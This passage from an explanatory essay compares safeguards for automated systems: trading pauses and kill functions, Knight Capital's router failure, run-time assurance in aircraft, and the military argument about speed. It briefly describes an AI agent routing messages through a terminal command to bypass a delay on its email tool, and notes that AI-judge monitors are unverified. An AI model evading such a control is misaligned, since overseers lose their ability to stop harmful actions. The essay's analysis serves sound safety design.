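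Delaying actions on one route can also shift the harm to another. Duffy said that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, orders went to electronic markets with fewer buyers, which made the falls worse. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund manager's program that had begun the heavy selling continued until 2:51, nearly six minutes after the pause. Like the rerouted orders, an agent's messages could bypass a 30-second delay on its email tool if the agent sent them through a terminal command.

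The right length for a delay depends on what people have to do during it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising US regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. A longer pause would also hold up every legitimate trade. No delay helps if nobody is watching. Knight's staff had 89 minutes between the first error email and the opening of the market, but did not act on it. McDaniel's level 7, where the system acts unless the pilot objects, also depends on someone watching.

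### Undoing the harm, or stopping automatically

Exchanges can reverse some harm afterward by cancelling trades. In the weeks after the flash crash, they cancelled nearly 21,000 trades from the crash that they judged erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. This gives people days rather than seconds to examine a trade, but it also means that no trade is quite final. A trader who buys shares at a low price in good faith and resells them may later have the purchase cancelled but still have to deliver the shares.

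Undoing an action doesn't necessarily undo its consequences. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Other people gained or lost money by trading at those prices, and cancelling Knight's own trades would not have put all of them back where they started. Similarly, restoring files an agent deleted doesn't help a customer who has already acted on the wrong email.

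An automatic stop acts without waiting for a person to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Knight had stops that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had none for the router. If only a person can restart the system, the fault can't resume by itself as it did with MCAS on the 737 MAX, and the person has no deadline for deciding. An automatic restart suited the five-second pause, which was meant to gather new orders, but would not have suited a broken router.

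Automatic stops interrupt useful work, and people under pressure may restart a system before finding the cause. Stops can also do harm when many trigger at once. During the flash crash, many high-speed trading firms' systems paused automatically as prices swung, and some firms left the market. These were sensible precautions for each firm, but together they removed so many buyers that shares in some well-known companies briefly sold for a cent.

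### The rules for trading now

American trading rules rely mainly on checks made before an order reaches the exchange. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that these checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out the trade. The broker sets the limits but must be able to justify them, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

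The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Its compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, checked that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the fault had cost.

Exchanges add a second layer of protection in case a bad order gets past the broker. The table is based on Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's summary of the rules for shares, and CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, which covers futures.

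| What the price does | What the exchange does |
|---|---|
| One stock reaches the edge of a band around its average price over the last five minutes | Limits trading in that stock, and may pause it |
| The whole share market falls 7% or 13% in a day | Halts all share trading for 15 minutes, once a day at each level, but not after 3:25 pm |
| The whole share market falls 20% in a day | Halts all share trading until the next day |
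| A share-index future moves 3.5% within an hour overnight | Pauses trading in it for two minutes |

Price movements trigger these pauses, whether or not anyone has made an error. Interactive Brokers describes several brief trading pauses in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after the US announced a pause in tariffs. Traders had a good reason to change their prices that day, but they still had to wait.

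The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also remains part of UK law, requires trading firms to combine preset limits with an override. Before a firm uses a trading program, it must set limits on the number of different securities the program trades, the number, price and value of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it uses. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

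A kill function would have only partly solved Knight's problem. It cancels waiting orders but not completed trades, and Knight had made 4 million of those. A person still has to decide to use it, so it has the same delays as any other override. But the regulation also requires firms to be able to identify the program and the trader or client behind every order, and Knight's staff spent much of their 45 minutes looking for that kind of information. It also requires compliance staff to have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who can use it.

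The override must also have a backup outside the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders at the member's request when its own systems can't. Like ending the processes on the machine that ran Yue's email agent, this doesn't depend on the faulty program.

Firms don't always follow written rules well. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* summarises the UK regulator's review of ten trading firms. Most understood their obligations, but the regulator found weaknesses in how firms tested, introduced and supervised their programs.

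### Run-time assurance

Engineers use a related method, called run-time assurance, for controllers too complex to verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple monitor compares the machine's state with a set limit. If the machine gets too close to the limit, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, because these keep the machine safe whatever the complex controller does. The X-62A's safety trips follow this pattern with a human pilot as the backup, and Auto GCAS protects an aircraft the same way, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

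Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, show what it takes to write down such a limit. They designed a ground-collision system for a simulated F-16. Their method starts with a function that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary, such as its height above a safety margin over the ground. A rule then keeps the function from falling below zero. In simplified form, for an aircraft descending toward flat ground, the rule is

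**upward acceleration ≥ (a × rate of descent) − (b × height above the margin)**

The engineers choose the numbers a and b. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.25, and the aircraft is descending at 200 feet per second. At 800 feet above the margin, the right side is 200 − 200, or zero, so the pilot can keep descending at the same rate for the moment. If the aircraft were still descending that fast at 600 feet, the right side would be 50. The aircraft would have to accelerate upward at 50 feet per second squared, or about 1.6 G on top of the 1 G that holds it up in level flight, and the software would pull up that hard if the pilot didn't.

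With fixed values for a and b, the software might step in too early in one kind of dive and too late in another. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore vary the settings with the aircraft's speed, pitch and bank, so that the pull comes late and hard, as pilots prefer. A second set of rules keeps the recovery from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. The system prevented a crash in 849 of 850 simulated dives with random starting conditions. The one failure shows that a method backed by a mathematical proof can still fail, because the proof covers only situations that meet its assumptions.

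### Why this is hard for open-ended software tasks

An aircraft's height can be measured, and everyone agrees that it must not reach zero. There is no comparable measure for an agent tidying an inbox. A program can count deleted emails, but the count doesn't measure harm, since the owner may want 500 advertisements deleted and still find the loss of one message from her lawyer disastrous. Whether a deletion does harm depends on what she will need next month, which even she may not know.

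The monitor also has to predict what each action will do. Auto GCAS can predict an aircraft's path a few seconds ahead, but the effect of a terminal command may depend on the contents of a file the monitor hasn't read, or on how another company's server responds.

The backup needs a safe manoeuvre as well, and a software agent has no equivalent of pulling up. It can often stop safely, but not halfway through moving customer records between live databases. Reversing the move might be safe, or it might erase orders customers have placed in the meantime. The right choice depends on the task, and an open-ended agent can face tasks its designers never considered.

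One safeguard is to have another AI model judge each action, as Claude Code's auto mode does. But that monitor is complex, and nobody has verified it in the sense engineers use the word. It makes harm less likely but doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that run-time assurance is meant to give.

Designers can instead put exact limits around the task, even if they can't define harm within it. An agent can work on a copy of a database without the password for the real one. It can have a budget of $50, or permission to archive emails but not to delete them. These rules are simple enough to check and don't depend on the agent's judgement. But they don't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so they either allow some harm or block some of the agent's work. A person can take an hour to decide whether to apply the changes in the copy to the real database, but has to check the whole result rather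 than one step.

### The argument from a faster opponent

A pause in trading stops everyone, but an opinion article published by The Cipher Brief, a national-security site, argues that in war a side that pauses for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. AI can reduce the time needed to observe and understand a situation to almost nothing, but the whole process runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide. An opponent who removes the person from the decision can act many times before the other side responds.

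The article's best evidence comes from computer security. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which researchers maintain to track the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. If attackers need only minutes, a defender who waits for a person to review each repair may approve it too late to prevent a break-in.

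A human check that has become a formality is even worse, because it takes time without adding safety. The article describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government computer systems through American "escorts", who entered the changes for them. The escorts were there to satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign access, but often didn't understand what they were entering.

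Hill and Gerras add that delays accumulate in a fast battle, because each late decision leaves the recommendations waiting behind it more out of date. They expect people who can't keep up to start changing the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions alone. That would also undermine preset limits, because someone who raises a limit during a battle has less time to think about a decision that the limit was meant to settle in advance.

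One reply is that people also exercise control when they set a system's limits. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, counts "upstream design authority" as a form of meaningful human involvement, alongside the ability to override a system at the moment of decision. A commander who permits a system to shoot down only incoming missiles, within one area and for one hour, has made a real decision, and the system can then act without delay. The Cipher Brief's author similarly concludes that if operators can't check what the system does, more of the blame belongs to the developers, commanders and policymakers who decided what it was allowed to do.

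But people who set limits in advance must guess what the battle will be like, and the US Army guessed wrong about Patriot in Iraq. Annett and Giordano acknowledge that more autonomy removes deliberation from the moment of action. They propose adjusting autonomy to the mission and its risks, and requiring a person's approval when a situation passes a defined threshold. This restores some judgement, but a fast opponent could exploit each wait for approval.

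The other reply is that speed may not be worth so much. A fast system that is wrong reaches the wrong result sooner, as Knight's did, and in war that result might be an attack on an ally or an escalation that neither side wanted. During 14 seconds of the flash crash, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, mostly to one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Two automated forces could react to each other in the same way, with much worse consequences.

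The speed argument is strong for some actions and weak for others. The Cipher Brief article also makes this distinction, and calls for separate rules for actions that people can and can't reverse. A person can usually check an AI's repair to an isolated computer afterwards, because someone can undo a bad repair. A person has to check a missile strike beforehand. Even for a strike, most of the time an AI saves comes from sorting sensor data, which it can do at full speed without harming anyone. Giving a person ten seconds to make the final decision loses only part of that advantage, though against an incoming missile ten seconds may be all the time there is.

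The trading pause worked without putting anyone at a disadvantage because the exchange could impose it on every trader at once. Two opposing armed forces have no comparable authority over them, so they would have to agree before the fighting to a pause that binds both, and each would need a way to know that the other's machines had also stopped.
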